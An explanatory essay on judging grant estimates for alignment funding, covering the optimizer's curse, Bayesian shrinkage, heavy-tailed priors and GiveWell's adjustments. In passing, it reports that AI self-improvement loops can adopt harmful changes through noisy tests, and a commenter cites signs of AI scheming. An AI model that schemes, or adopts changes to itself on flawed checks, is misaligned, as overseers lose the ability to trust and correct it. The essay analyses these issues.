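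The argument that an estimate leaves out routes to success is also easy to abuse. An applicant who lists eight independent ways for a project to pay off, and gives each a 10 per cent chance, gets a 57 per cent chance that at least one will. If the true figure for each is 2 per cent, the chance is 15 per cent. This is the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse, because small overestimates accumulate across alternative routes as small underestimates do across required steps. In an appendix to their paper, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use a die to show that the answer can be 9 or 91 per cent depending on how someone lists the scenarios. The best guide is how often, in a funder's own records, people used the results of past grants in ways the applicants had not foreseen.

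### Telling the two errors apart

A funder can usually tell in a few minutes whether a chain's estimate is likely to be too high or too low. It helps to know who wrote it, since applicants have reason to round probabilities up and sceptics have reason to add stages. To guard against his own hopes, Kaufman decided before building his model how high the probability would have to be for him to sign up for cryonics.

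If the product is tiny and most of the links are probabilities between 30 and 70 per cent, the funder should work out how likely each link would have to be for the whole chain to have an even chance. The average would have to be 87 per cent over five links, or 93 per cent over ten. If such figures seem reasonable once the earlier links are taken as given, the estimate is probably too low. To check, the funder can tell a colleague, as if it were news, that all the earlier links have succeeded, and ask how likely the last one now is. The new guess may also be lower than the original, as it should be if the most persuasive training programmes attract weaker candidates. The funder can then cross out one link at a time and ask whether the outcome could still happen without it.

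By these tests, the 2043 forecast is probably too low, because its middling probabilities share a common cause and its critic named a plausible way to bypass several of the steps. The estimate for Grant B is more likely to be too high. Its chain starts from a headcount of 100, and its author wants the money. Its 10 per cent share of career changers is low because few people change career, not because the author was reluctant to give a high figure.

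## The optimizer's curse: why the top-ranked option disappoints

The top-ranked option can disappoint even when the people who rated the options were not too optimistic overall. Suppose a funder's staff assess 30 proposals, rating some too high and others too low, so that their errors average zero. If the funder pays for the proposal with the highest estimate, it should still expect a result below that estimate, because a proposal usually comes top partly because it is good and partly because the staff overrated it.

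The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. They define an option's true value as the expected value that an analysis with unlimited time and money would find. A funder has only an estimate, which is the true value plus noise.

### Smith and Winkler's result

If three proposals all have a true value of zero, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, each estimate is right on average. But the highest of the three averages 0.85, so a funder who chooses it gets, on average, 0.85 less than expected. The average disappointment is 0.56 with two proposals, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. With thirty it is about 2, according to a textbook passage that Muehlhauser (2011) quotes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. Doubling the standard deviation of the noise doubles the average disappointment.

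The proof takes one line, which Ben-Haim (2019) gives in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*. Call the option with the highest estimate the pick, and the option with the highest true value the best. Then:

estimate(pick) − value(pick) ≥ estimate(pick) − value(best) ≥ estimate(best) − value(best)

The first step holds because no option has a higher true value than the best, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than the pick. The last expression is the error in the estimate for one fixed option, which averages zero if the estimates are unbiased. So the disappointment, the first expression, must average zero or more. It averages zero only if the best option always gets the highest estimate. The proof holds even if the noise is not normal, independent or equal across options.

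Identical true values are the worst case, because then only noise separates the estimates. Smith and Winkler also tried three options with equally spaced true values. With a gap of one standard deviation of the noise, a funder picks the best option 73 per cent of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. With a gap of two, these figures are 92 per cent and 0.21. Smith and Winkler's 2007 *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* attributes the original paper's lower disappointments of 0.22 and 0.05 to a simulation error. As the gap widens, the curse therefore fades more slowly than they first thought. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) similarly proves that, for models scored on a growing set of data, real differences between the models can only reduce the bias.

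### Bias, auctions and funding bars

If the funder paid for all 30 proposals and checked the results, it would find no overall bias in the estimates. The bias appears only among the proposals it selects, so an audit of the staff's methods could find nothing wrong.

The optimizer's curse is mathematically similar to the winner's curse in auctions. When several bidders each estimate the value of an item that is worth the same to all of them, the winner tends to have overestimated it, as Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations*. The optimizer's curse needs no rival bidders, since a single funder can estimate many items and choose one. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), however, treats the two curses as the same thing, a case of regression to the mean, in which extreme measurements tend to be less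 extreme when repeated.

A funder who assesses proposals one at a time has the same problem if they accept only those above a bar. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives an example involving AI systems that test and adopt changes to themselves. A proposed change makes the system worse by one unit, and the test that measures it is right on average but has noise with a standard deviation of one unit. The system adopts the change only when the test shows an improvement. In those cases the test result is too high by 1.53 units on average, so the harmful change looks like an improvement of about half a unit.

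The curse can also inflate an estimate before anyone ranks it. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman describes a 2007 paper he published with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu about plans that contain many later decisions. If an analyst assumes that people will take the better-looking option at each decision, and uses those options' estimated payoffs to value the plan, the result will be too high. The organisers of Grant B, the training programme, would make this mistake if they assumed that each trainee would join the most promising agenda and then used that agenda's estimated value in their chain.

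### Why the noisiest options rise to the top

If every estimate is equally noisy, the curse inflates the top estimate but gives no option an unfair advantage. If some estimates are noisier than others, the noisier options have an advantage. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. One label reads 50 and is almost exactly right. The other nine boxes hold 45 coins each, but their labels can be wrong by up to about 20 coins, and they read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Five of these labels exceed 50, and anyone who trusts the labels will take the box marked 60, which holds fewer coins than the box marked 50.

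In early 2026 titotal simulated a charity evaluator with the same problem. The charities' true effects followed a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. The evaluator's errors had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 50. With 30 charities and 10,000 runs, the evaluator typically overestimated the top-ranked charity by about 50 lives, or 25 per cent. It picked the truly best charity slightly more than half the time.

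Next, titotal made 15 of the 30 charities speculative. Their true effects came from the same distribution as before, but the errors in their estimates were four times as large. A speculative charity now ranked first in 93 per cent of runs, and it was usually the wrong choice. An evaluator who picked the best-looking of the 15 non-speculative charities saved nearly twice as many lives on average as one who picked the top-ranked charity overall.

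The reason is that larger errors spread the estimates out more. If true effects have a standard deviation of 100 and errors have a standard deviation of 50, the estimates have a standard deviation of 112. The estimates for speculative charities have a standard deviation of 224. An estimate above 300 lives is therefore about 25 times as likely for a speculative charity, although speculative charities are no better on average and no more likely to be outstanding.

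Noise also reduces the number of lives saved when it is equally large for every charity, because it makes the ranking less informative. With errors of 200 for all 30 charities, the top pick saved 85 lives per million dollars, compared with 181 when the errors were 50. By titotal's calculation, research that cut the errors from 200 to 50 would be worth up to $53 million to an evaluator with $100 million, though titotal doesn't recommend that any real funder spend that much on it.

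Azizzadenesheli and colleagues prove that choosing the option with the highest estimate can work very badly. In their model, a chooser sees one estimate for each of many boxes and knows how noisy each estimate is, but not how the true values are distributed. If the noise is normal and equal for all boxes, choosing the highest estimate is the best policy. But if a few boxes have very noisy estimates and many have exact ones, one of the noisy boxes will almost certainly rank first. The chooser then gets at most four times the value of an average box, even if the best is worth vastly more. Subtracting a fixed multiple of each estimate's noise before ranking can fail in a similar way.

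A simpler rule has a better guarantee. The chooser picks a random fraction, keeps that fraction of the boxes with the least noise and takes the highest estimate among them. If enough of the boxes have little noise, this guarantees a fixed share of what someone who could see the true values would get. That share is small (1/80 if half the boxes have little noise), so the rule protects against disaster but doesn't ensure a good choice. Its advantage is that the chooser needs to know only which estimates are noisier, not by how much. *Regret Minimization with Noisy Observations* (2022) instead subtracts from each estimate an offset that depends on that estimate's noise.

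The same bias affects grants. If every link is uncertain by a factor of 3, Grant A's estimate is uncertain by a factor of 4.7 and Grant B's by a factor of 11.7. Suppose a funder receives ten research applications like A and ten training applications like B, all twenty have the same true value, and the errors are independent. A training application will have the highest estimate about 80 per cent of the time. In the median case, the top research estimate will be about 10 times too high and the top training estimate about 40 times too high. If the trainers had measured most of their links and the researchers had only guessed theirs, a research application could be more likely to rank first.

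This argument assumes that the noisier options don't also differ more in true value. A funder who has reason to think that training programmes range from useless to extraordinary, while research grants are all similar in value, should expect some of the very high estimates for training programmes to be real.

### Pessimism, portfolios and shared errors

Deducting the same amount from every estimate to offset the curse leaves the order unchanged, so the noisiest options keep their advantage. It can also require an implausibly large deduction. In titotal's model with errors of 200, the evaluator would have to underestimate every charity by an average of 350 lives to get the top one right, when even the best charity saves only about 200. The estimates would then be too low for about 95 per cent of the charities.

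Splitting the money among several top options reduces the overestimate but doesn't remove it, because the estimates for the second and third options are usually too high as well. Spreading the money also saved fewer lives than giving it all to the top charity, both when the estimates were equally uncertain and when the standard deviation of their errors ranged from 1 to 200. A small portfolio did better when one charity's estimate was ten times as uncertain as the rest and the evaluator didn't know it.

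Two commenters on titotal's later work give other reasons to diversify. One points out that a cause may have diminishing returns, so the thousandth person to join it contributes less than the first. The other worries that a funder known to pay for whatever has the highest estimate will attract inflated estimates, which seems a real danger when applicants write their own causal chains.

The curse is weaker when options share the same errors. Smith and Winkler imagine two equally valuable options, with each estimate equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 per cent of the time, and the funder then chooses an overestimated option. If the errors always match, both estimates are too high half the time and too low the other half, so the chosen estimate is right on average. Their example of shared error is several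 plans for developing one oil field, which all depend on the same guess about how much oil is there. In titotal's simulations, the top pick's real value rose as the errors became more correlated, and perfectly correlated errors left the charities in the correct order.

A funder's estimates for ten training programmes probably share an error about how much time trainees will have to do useful research before AI systems overtake them. That error raises or lowers all ten estimates together, so it doesn't affect which programme comes first. But it does affect the comparison between a training programme and a research project that will finish next year. The curse is therefore likely to distort rankings less within one kind of work than between kinds.

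### A model of ranking threats to humanity

Many alignment chains depend on the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, and titotal has argued that the optimizer's curse inflates estimates of it too. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (2026) models a researcher who assesses 100 possible causes of human extinction. The true probabilities of these causes follow a power law that starts at one in 10 million, in which threats at least ten times as dangerous are ten times as rare. The researcher's errors are log-normal with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude (a factor of 100), which reflects how widely experts disagree in surveys.

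Over several thousand runs, the top-ranked threat typically appeared to have about a one in 100 chance of causing extinction when the true chance was about one in a million. The median overestimate was about 60,000-fold. The result varies widely with the settings, as titotal's tests show.

| Settings | Median overestimate of the top threat |
|---|---|
| Original model | About 60,000 times |
| 10 threats instead of 100 | About 1,000 times |
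| 1,000 threats | About 1 million times |
| Researcher underestimates every threat, by a factor of 1,000 on average | Still ten times or more |
| Wider range of true risks, and errors of 1.5 orders of magnitude | More than 100 times |
| Wide range of true risks, 10 threats, errors of one order of magnitude and a strong bias towards low estimates | None: the estimate is too low |

In another test, half the threats were speculative, with errors of two orders of magnitude, and half were better understood, with errors of one order of magnitude. The top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-understood one but was actually about a quarter as dangerous. For comparison, the philosopher Toby Ord has estimated that the existential risk from AI is 100 times that from nuclear war.

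The commenter dan.pandori objected that the choice of settings fully explains the result. The true risks in the example run lay within a factor of about 100 of each other, while the errors spanned eight orders of magnitude. The commenter thought the first range was much too narrow and the second probably too wide, since combining many people's estimates should cancel some of the noise. In reply, titotal ran the model with a wider range of risks and smaller errors, which produced the "more than 100 times" in the table. The choice of settings therefore explains most of the 60,000, but not the whole effect.

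Another commenter, Jack_S, argued that the researcher in the model never learns anything, while real estimators update on evidence. Jack_S's examples of such evidence were AI systems' growing cyber capabilities, signs of scheming, and studies of whether AI helps people engineer pathogens. Jack_S also argued that several people identified AI as a danger independently, often long before anyone ranked threats. Finally, Jack_S objected that the model assumes from the start that almost no threats are highly probable.

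The original post already addresses part of this. If a researcher's first estimate is 50,000 times too high and discussion lowers it by a factor of 100, it is still 500 times too high. No experiment measures the probability of extinction the way a trial can settle whether a drug works. In a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which paid participants for persuading others, few changed their minds. On independence, titotal replies that the researchers who estimate these risks form a close community and may have passed on an early error.

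Jack_S is right that the model provides little evidence about the true risk from AI. titotal chose its arbitrary starting point of one in 10 million so that the top estimates would resemble published ones. The model can still show how large the overestimate would be for a given amount of error. By titotal's rule of thumb, each order of magnitude removed from the error cuts the overestimate by a factor of about 100, so if the errors were one order of magnitude instead of two, the estimate for the top threat would be about 600 times too high. Evidence about what AI systems can do and how they behave must reduce the error somewhat, but nobody has measured by how much.

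A funder who has already decided to support alignment research can rank Grants A and B without settling the probability of an AI catastrophe. That probability is a common factor in both chains, so dividing it by 600 would divide both estimates by 600 and leave their order unchanged. The probability could matter a great deal to someone choosing between AI safety and global health.

### When the curse changes a decision

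If the options are alike and their estimates are equally noisy, the one with the highest estimate is still the best choice, but the funder should expect less from it than its estimate. Gelman makes this point about the word "curse", saying that the optimizer's only mistake is expecting too much.

Experiments in business support this. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates the overestimate of the chosen option from regret, the value lost by failing to choose the best one. Regret depends only on which option the decision-maker picks. In the paper's simulations, where the options had equally variable outcomes, uncorrected estimates were the best guide to that choice whenever the options really differed. Corrections gave better forecasts of the winner's performance in many cases, but they can make an estimate too variable for a manager to tell whether the winner beats the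 existing product.

The decision can change when some estimates are noisier than others, as in the coin boxes, because the order is then unreliable. It can also change when the funder has a dependable alternative. Suppose the top new proposal has an estimate of 0.6 used results, and the same £200,000 would extend an established programme that reliably produces 0.4. If the proposal's true value is below 0.4 and the curse has inflated it to 0.6, the established programme is the better choice, even if the proposal is the best of the new ones. How far to mark down the 0.6 depends on the noise and on what the funder believed beforehand, and Bayesian shrinkage is a way to calculate it.

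The curse also affects what a funder should investigate. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post recommends testing the most promising options most thoroughly, then penalising whatever uncertainty remains when choosing. Jack_S adds that a very uncertain option can be the most worth studying, since a clear answer could redirect many people's work. If Grant B came top, for example, the funder could spend a few thousand pounds tracing the programme's past trainees before committing the full £200,000.

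## Bayesian shrinkage: how far to mark an estimate down

BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers by users' reviews, needs to stop a beer with three five-star reviews from outranking one with hundreds of slightly lower ones. In 2011 it did this by giving every beer the equivalent of ten extra reviews at 3.66 stars, the site average. A beer with three real five-star reviews then scored 3.97, and one with a hundred scored 4.88.

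Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used this example in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) to argue that donors should treat estimates of a charity's impact in much the same way. The ten extra reviews act as a prior, which is what one would believe about a beer before reading its reviews. Shrinkage moves estimates towards the prior, moving noisier estimates further.

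### Deriving the formula

Suppose the true values of the grants a funder might consider follow a normal distribution, the prior, with mean m and variance τ². The estimate e for one grant equals its true value v plus normally distributed noise with mean zero and variance σ².

By Bayes' rule, the probability of each possible v, given the estimate, is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of getting e if v were the true value. Both are normal curves, so their product is proportional to:

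exp(−(v − m)²/2τ² − (e − v)²/2σ²)

The exponent is quadratic in v, so the result is another normal curve. It peaks where (v − m)/τ² = (e − v)/σ². Solving for v gives the adjusted estimate:

adjusted estimate = m + k(e − m), where k = 1/(1 + σ²/τ²)

Here k is the shrinkage factor, the weight given to the estimate. If the noise has the same standard deviation as the prior, k is 1/2 and the estimate moves halfway to the prior mean. If the noise has twice the prior's standard deviation, k is 1/5, and at ten times it is about 1/100. The remaining variance is (1 − k)τ². Dario Amodei wrote up the mathematics for Karnofsky's post.

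BeerAdvocate's rule has the same form. It gives the average rating of a beer with n reviews a weight of n/(n + 10), which equals 1/(1 + 10/n). The noise variance of an average is also inversely proportional to the number of reviews.

Shrinkage also raises estimates that are below the prior mean, so it differs from general pessimism. If the prior and the noise are correctly specified, ranking by adjusted estimates removes the disappointment that the optimizer's curse causes. *Overcoming the winner’s curse*, a paper on product tests at Amazon, explains that the adjusted estimate already takes the test result into account, so selecting on that result adds no further bias on average.

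### Grants A and B after shrinkage

We work with logs to apply the formula to a product of guesses. Suppose a typical £200,000 grant yields 0.06 used results. Grant A, the year of research, has an estimate of 0.2, or about 3 times typical. Grant B, the training programme, has an estimate of 0.6, or 10 times typical. On a log10 scale, a typical grant is at 0, A is at 0.477 and B is at 1.

If the prior has a standard deviation of 0.5 on this scale, about 68 per cent of grants lie within a factor of 3.2 of typical and about 95 per cent within a factor of 10. If each link is off by a factor of 3, its error has a standard deviation of 0.477 and a variance of 0.228. The noise variance is then 0.455 for A's two links and 1.138 for B's five.

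For A, k = 1/(1 + 0.455/0.25) = 0.35. The adjusted log is 0.35 × 0.477 = 0.169, so the median is 10^0.169, or 1.48 times typical.

For B, k = 1/(1 + 1.138/0.25) = 0.18. The adjusted log is 0.18, so the median is 1.51 times typical.

B's lead has shrunk from more than threefold to 2 per cent. The means are 2.26 for A and 2.61 for B, which has more uncertainty left. The results below change one assumption at a time and are given as multiples of a typical grant.

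| Change | A, median | B, median | A, mean | B, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.48 | 1.51 | 2.26 | 2.61 |
| B's links are off by a factor of 5 | 1.48 | 1.24 | 2.26 | 2.26 |
| B's organisers count attendance exactly | 1.48 | 1.64 | 2.26 | 2.76 |
| Prior has a standard deviation of 0.25 | 1.14 | 1.13 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| Prior has a standard deviation of 1 | 2.13 | 2.94 | 4.88 | 12.0 |

Shrinkage removes most of B's lead in most rows, but it reverses the ranking only when the comparison uses medians and either B's estimate is noisier or the prior is narrower. B is ahead or level on the mean in every row. The mean is still the figure to use, provided the assumed tail is realistic.

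The estimates also contain little information. Under the original prior, an unassessed grant has a mean of 1.94 times typical. Assessment raised A's mean only to 2.26 and B's only to 2.61, although B's chain appeared to show that B was ten times as good as a typical grant.

If A and B had equally noisy estimates and the same prior, k would be the same for both, so shrinkage would not change their order. Because B's estimate is noisier, it must be higher than A's for the two to rank equally. Ranked by the median, B's estimate must be 8.7 times typical to match A's estimate of 3 times typical. Different priors can also change the order, for example if past training programmes have typically done better than past research grants.

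### Karnofsky's case against literal estimates

Karnofsky was criticising donors who admit that an estimate is very rough but use it as it stands because it is as likely to be too low as too high. He pointed out that this gives them no reason to prefer a well-grounded estimate to a wild guess. Someone who could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit would have to let the child drown if they guessed that $1,000 of medical research might save two lives. Charities would also have an incentive to pick a cause with a high theoretical value and disclose nothing about their results.

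Some donors multiply an estimate they distrust by 10 or 20 per cent to be safe. Karnofsky objected that such discounts may be unrelated to how noisy the estimate is, how strong the prior is or how far apart the two are. He had the same objection to the method that Toby Ord and colleagues use to adjust for the chance that an argument is wrong.

His main illustration is Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands $10 and threatens to use magic to harm an enormous number of people if refused. Suppose the claimed value of paying is X. A sceptic who gives the threat a 0.01 per cent chance of being real still values paying at 0.0001X, so the mugger can always win by naming a larger X.

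Karnofsky instead starts from a prior, based on life experience, in which the value of an action has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The mugger claims a value of X, but the claim is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of X. The shrinkage factor is then 1/(1 + X²), and the adjusted value is X/(1 + X²). A claim of 1 is worth 0.5, a claim of 10 about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001, so beyond X = 1 a more extravagant threat should count for less.

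This result depends on the noise growing as fast as the claim. If the noise stayed the same, k would too, and a larger claim would always count for more. In a comment on the post, Ord agreed that people should adjust estimates towards a prior but thought a normal or log-normal prior was wrong for the mugger.

The log-scale formula reduces the reward for exaggeration but doesn't remove it. If Grant B's applicant had claimed 100 times typical instead of 10, with the same noise in each link, the adjusted median would have risen from 1.51 to 2.29. A funder who uses the formula should therefore also assume more noise when a number looks inflated.

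Karnofsky still didn't recommend running the formula on most charities. The formula needs a reference class, and he couldn't say whether a deworming charity should be compared with other deworming charities, all health charities or all charitable spending. He thought a prior limited to what he could name and justify would often be less accurate than his intuition, so he preferred to state the intuition openly and let other people challenge it. He also put more weight on conclusions supported by several unrelated lines of analysis, because combining independent estimates reduces noise.

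### Priors with heavy tails

The normal-normal formula uses the same k for modest and very large estimates if they are equally noisy. That is wrong if the prior has heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution.

Technology companies can estimate a prior from their past A/B tests, in which they show two versions of a product to randomly chosen users and compare the results. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019) explain how to do this with thousands of tests in *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*. Their main example is Microsoft's search engine Bing, where most changes have tiny effects and a few have large ones. A small measured improvement is therefore probably luck and needs heavy shrinkage, even if it just reaches statistical significance, while an extreme result is more likely to be real and needs very little.

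With this shrinkage, Bing should adopt any change whose measured effect is at least 0.47 standard errors above zero, if adoption costs nothing. If adoption costs as much as a 0.01 per cent gain in quality is worth, the threshold rises to 2.39 standard errors, because shrinkage greatly reduces small measured effects. If adoption costs five times as much as that, the threshold rises only to 3.61, because shrinkage reduces large effects very little.

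Azevedo and colleagues studied about 1,500 Bing experiments in a 2018 draft, *A/B Testing*, and found tails so heavy that the fitted distribution has no finite variance. The published version, *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020), concludes that a company with very heavy tails should test more ideas, possibly with fewer users each, because even a small test can detect an enormous effect. The equivalent for a research funder would be to make many small grants and then expand the outstanding ones, which works only if early results can show which projects are outstanding.

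In the simulation of a charity evaluator, titotal also tried giving the charities' true effects a heavier-tailed distribution. The overestimate of the top charity shrank as the tail grew heavier, until estimates and true values nearly matched. The best charity was then so far ahead that errors of ordinary size seldom pushed another above it. Skewing the distribution towards good charities without lengthening its tail made little difference.

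*Better Priors for Bayesian Analysis of A/B Testing* (2026) suggests thinking of true effects as a mixture, in which most changes produce small improvements and some produce large ones. To build such a prior for grants, suppose nine in ten come from the original prior, with its standard deviation of 0.5, and one in ten comes from a wider distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5. The weight an estimate keeps on the log scale now depends on its size.

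| Estimate, as a multiple of typical | Weight with A's noise | Weight with B's noise |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Any, under the original prior | 0.35 | 0.18 |

An estimate of 1,000 times typical probably comes from an exceptional grant if the noise is A's, but more likely from an ordinary grant with a large error if the noise is B's. Heavy tails therefore justify trusting an extreme estimate only when the noise is low enough for it to stand out, as in Bing's tests, which typically had 20 million users. B's estimate of 10 times typical isn't extreme relative to its noise, since one standard deviation of that noise is a factor of 11.7.

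The means change much more under the new prior. A's rises from 2.26 to 2.5 and B's from 2.61 to 5.2, so B's mean is now about twice A's. More than half of B's mean comes from an 8 per cent chance that it belongs to the wide group. The result depends on the one in ten and the 1.5, which I chose without data because no funder has published a distribution of the true value of alignment grants.

### Where the prior comes from

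The width of the prior can matter as much as the estimate. David Barry, commenting on Karnofsky's post, took an estimate that treating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, saves a life for $100. He assumed that this figure described a charity in the top 5 per cent of those doing such work, and worked out the cost for a typical one. A typical charity would save a life for about $260 if the middle 95 per cent of charities differ by a factor of 10, and for $4,500 if they differ by a factor of 10,000.

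Chris Smith, a former GiveWell analyst who was responsible for its main cost-effectiveness models, thinks funders usually can't settle such questions. In *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (Smith, 2019), he accepts that shrinkage may work very well for an organisation with many past estimates and precise measurements of the outcomes. But few charitable programmes have such measurements, and many of the causes that interest his readers are new.

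Smith borrows the term "wrong-way reduction" from the writer David Chapman to describe replacing a hard problem with one that looks simple but turns out to be worse. These reductions often start by assuming something that people don't have, and Smith counts invented priors among them. As an example, he tries to guess the chance that somebody will emulate a whole human brain on a computer in his lifetime. He starts at 1 in 10,000, considers 1 in 100 and settles on 1 in 1,000. Treating every possibility as equally likely doesn't help either, because "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution".

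Smith also disputes Karnofsky's appeal to intuition. Anyone who can describe a prior can put it into the formula, however poorly justified it is. If Karnofsky finds that he can rarely do this, Smith argues, then his intuitions aren't priors, and he is recommending ordinary critical thinking. Calling it Bayesian makes it sound like a general mathematical method.

One reply is that leaving the prior out doesn't avoid the issue, because ranking by raw estimates gives the same order as setting k to 1 for every grant, which amounts to assuming an infinitely wide prior. Hardly anyone believes that a grant is as likely to be a million times better than typical as twice as good. Karnofsky rejected the argument that people with weak priors can take rough estimates literally, since everyone has at least seen the results of their own past actions. A funder can also try several priors, as in the table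 for Grants A and B, and see whether the ranking changes.

Smith could answer that a bad prior leaves much of the problem in place. If grants actually vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the funder assumes 1, the funder's median estimate for Grant B will be 2.9 times typical instead of the correct 1.5, and the funder will believe the correction has already been made. That is a good reason to publish the prior and the noise alongside the adjusted figure, but not to go back to the raw estimate of 10.

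Smith doesn't offer a formula of his own, but he recommends learning more about the subject, consulting experts, comparing several models and funding work whose effects become visible soon enough to test the models. Testing could eventually provide some of the missing data. GiveWell staff describe checking past grants against results in *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026). They had predicted that a programme paying Nigerian families small sums to vaccinate their children would avert 4,000 deaths. Their revised estimate was about 8,000, mainly because the programme cost half as much as expected. A programme of chlorine dispensers for drinking water had about a third of the expected users.

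These are revised estimates, since GiveWell didn't measure deaths directly in the vaccination programme. Even so, they show errors of a factor of 2 or 3 in programmes that GiveWell had studied closely. Alignment funders have much less evidence for most of the links in their causal chains.

### GiveWell's sceptical inputs

GiveWell doesn't apply the shrinkage formula to its final figures. Adam Salisbury, a researcher there, explains why in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*. Staff instead adjust each uncertain input until it matches what they believe, then multiply the adjusted inputs.

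GiveWell makes its largest adjustment to deworming. A trial in Kenya found that treating children for worms raised their adult income by about 10 per cent. GiveWell multiplies that effect by 0.13, partly because nobody has replicated it and partly because the children gained little extra schooling that could explain it. It multiplies the measured effect of vitamin A supplements on deaths by 0.74. It makes little or no adjustment for preventive malaria drugs, because the trials were good and their results broadly agreed.

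Cohen, in *GiveWell’s updated estimate of deworming and decay*, explains where the 0.13 comes from. Before seeing the trial, GiveWell would have expected an effect of about 1 per cent. The trial found 10 per cent, which raises GiveWell's best guess only to about 1.4 per cent. The 0.13 is the ratio of this final figure to the trial's, not a shrinkage factor. The final estimate lies only about 4 per cent of the way from the prior to the trial result, which in the normal-normal formula would require a noise variance about 24 times the prior variance.

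Cohen also adjusted the trial's three follow-up surveys separately. Their estimated effects on the log of income or spending were 0.234, 0.185 and 0.066, which GiveWell multiplied by 0.07, 0.08 and 0.19 respectively. The results were about 1.6, 1.5 and 1.3 per cent, so the adjustment removed most of a more than threefold difference between the surveys.

Noah Haber, a winner of a GiveWell contest for criticism of its work, proposed instead simulating the uncertainty in every input and ranking programmes by a low result, such as the 20th percentile. Salisbury replies that this would penalise uncertain programmes twice, since the inputs already include sceptical adjustments. GiveWell could remove those adjustments and shrink the final figure instead, but staff find it easier to judge whether an effect on income is plausible than whether a cost-effectiveness figure is.

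Another advantage of adjusting inputs is that the correction depends on which link made the estimate high. Suppose Grant B's organisers count attendance exactly, the other four links are off by a factor of 3, and each link has an equal share of the prior variance. If B reaches 10 times typical only because it attracts ten times as many people, it stays at 10, because the attendance count needs no correction. If it reaches 10 times typical only because of an optimistic guess about the last link, its median falls to 1.51. A single correction to the product gives 1.64 in both cases.

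The method works only if staff apply it everywhere, and Salisbury reports that they have not always done so. GiveWell used raw averages of very noisy tests to estimate how much mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide weakens bed nets. As a result, it cut the nets' estimated effect by 59 per cent in Chad but only 14 per cent in neighbouring Nigeria, and may have sent too little money to Chad. Shrinking both figures towards a regional average would have reduced the gap.

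Leaving an input at zero can also be less cautious than it looks. Joshi (2022), in *GiveWell’s approach to supplementary adjustments uses questionable priors*, points out that GiveWell implicitly starts from zero for various side effects of a programme. That is sceptical about possible benefits but generous about possible harms. If an alignment funder leaves out possible gains in AI capability because nobody can measure them, the funder is making the same generous assumption.

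Other funders make cruder corrections. In 2025, Coefficient Giving, which also funds global health work, compared its estimates with GiveWell's. Its figures were 1.11 times GiveWell's for grants GiveWell had recommended, but roughly 3 times GiveWell's for its own grants, many of which support policy work and research (*Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026*, 2025). It gave both organisations' views equal weight and now uses a conversion factor of 1.6. Applying one factor to a whole portfolio can't correct the ranking within it, and this comparison suggests that the speculative grants need a larger mark-down than the rest.

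Adjusting the inputs can't repair a model that has the wrong structure, as Salisbury acknowledges. GiveWell's deworming model assumed that, without GiveWell's funding, children would face the same risk of infection as before any programme began. But in Kenya, years of treatment had cut the prevalence of intestinal worms from about 32 per cent to 6 per cent, so the model probably overestimated the value of continuing. When GiveWell (2025) approved a final year of funding for Kenya, it no longer considered deworming a high priority, partly for this reason and partly because the grants took up too much staff time. The 0.13 adjustment had reduced the estimated effect of treating an infected child, but the model still assumed that far too many children would be infected.

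## Cluster thinking: limiting what one uncertain argument can decide

Shrinkage still produces a single estimate for each grant and ranks the grants by it. If a funder has underestimated the noise or left out something important, one very large estimate can decide the ranking even after a heavy discount. In 2014 Holden Karnofsky described a different safeguard in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, which is to consider the decision from several angles and limit how much any uncertain angle can affect it.

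Sequence thinking bases a decision on one model that combines every consideration in a single chain or formula. Cluster thinking weighs the results of several models and limits how much any uncertain one can influence the decision. These models can range from a crude comparison, such as "this plan resembles others that went badly", to a detailed estimate of a causal chain.

### Vaccines or space colonies

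Karnofsky imagines a donor choosing between a charity that vaccinates children and one that does basic research to improve the odds of space colonisation. A donor who uses sequence thinking estimates how many lives each would save per dollar. They halve the vaccination charity's figure because its costs and evidence may look better than they are, then halve it again for doubts about the organisation. They cut the space charity's figure by 95 per cent because the calculation is speculative, then by 75 per cent for doubts about the organisation, by 80 per cent because experts seem to prefer vaccination, and by 95 per cent because charities like the vaccination one have a better record. The space charity's figure is still higher, so the donor chooses it.

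The example has no figures for lives saved, but the cuts imply a minimum for the space charity's original lead. The vaccination charity's estimate is cut to a quarter, and the space charity's is cut to 0.05 × 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.05, or one part in 8,000. For the space charity to stay ahead after these cuts, its original estimate must have been more than 2,000 times larger. Guesses about how many people might one day live in space can easily produce a lead that large. If the original estimate had been a billion times larger, the space charity would still win by a factor of 500,000.

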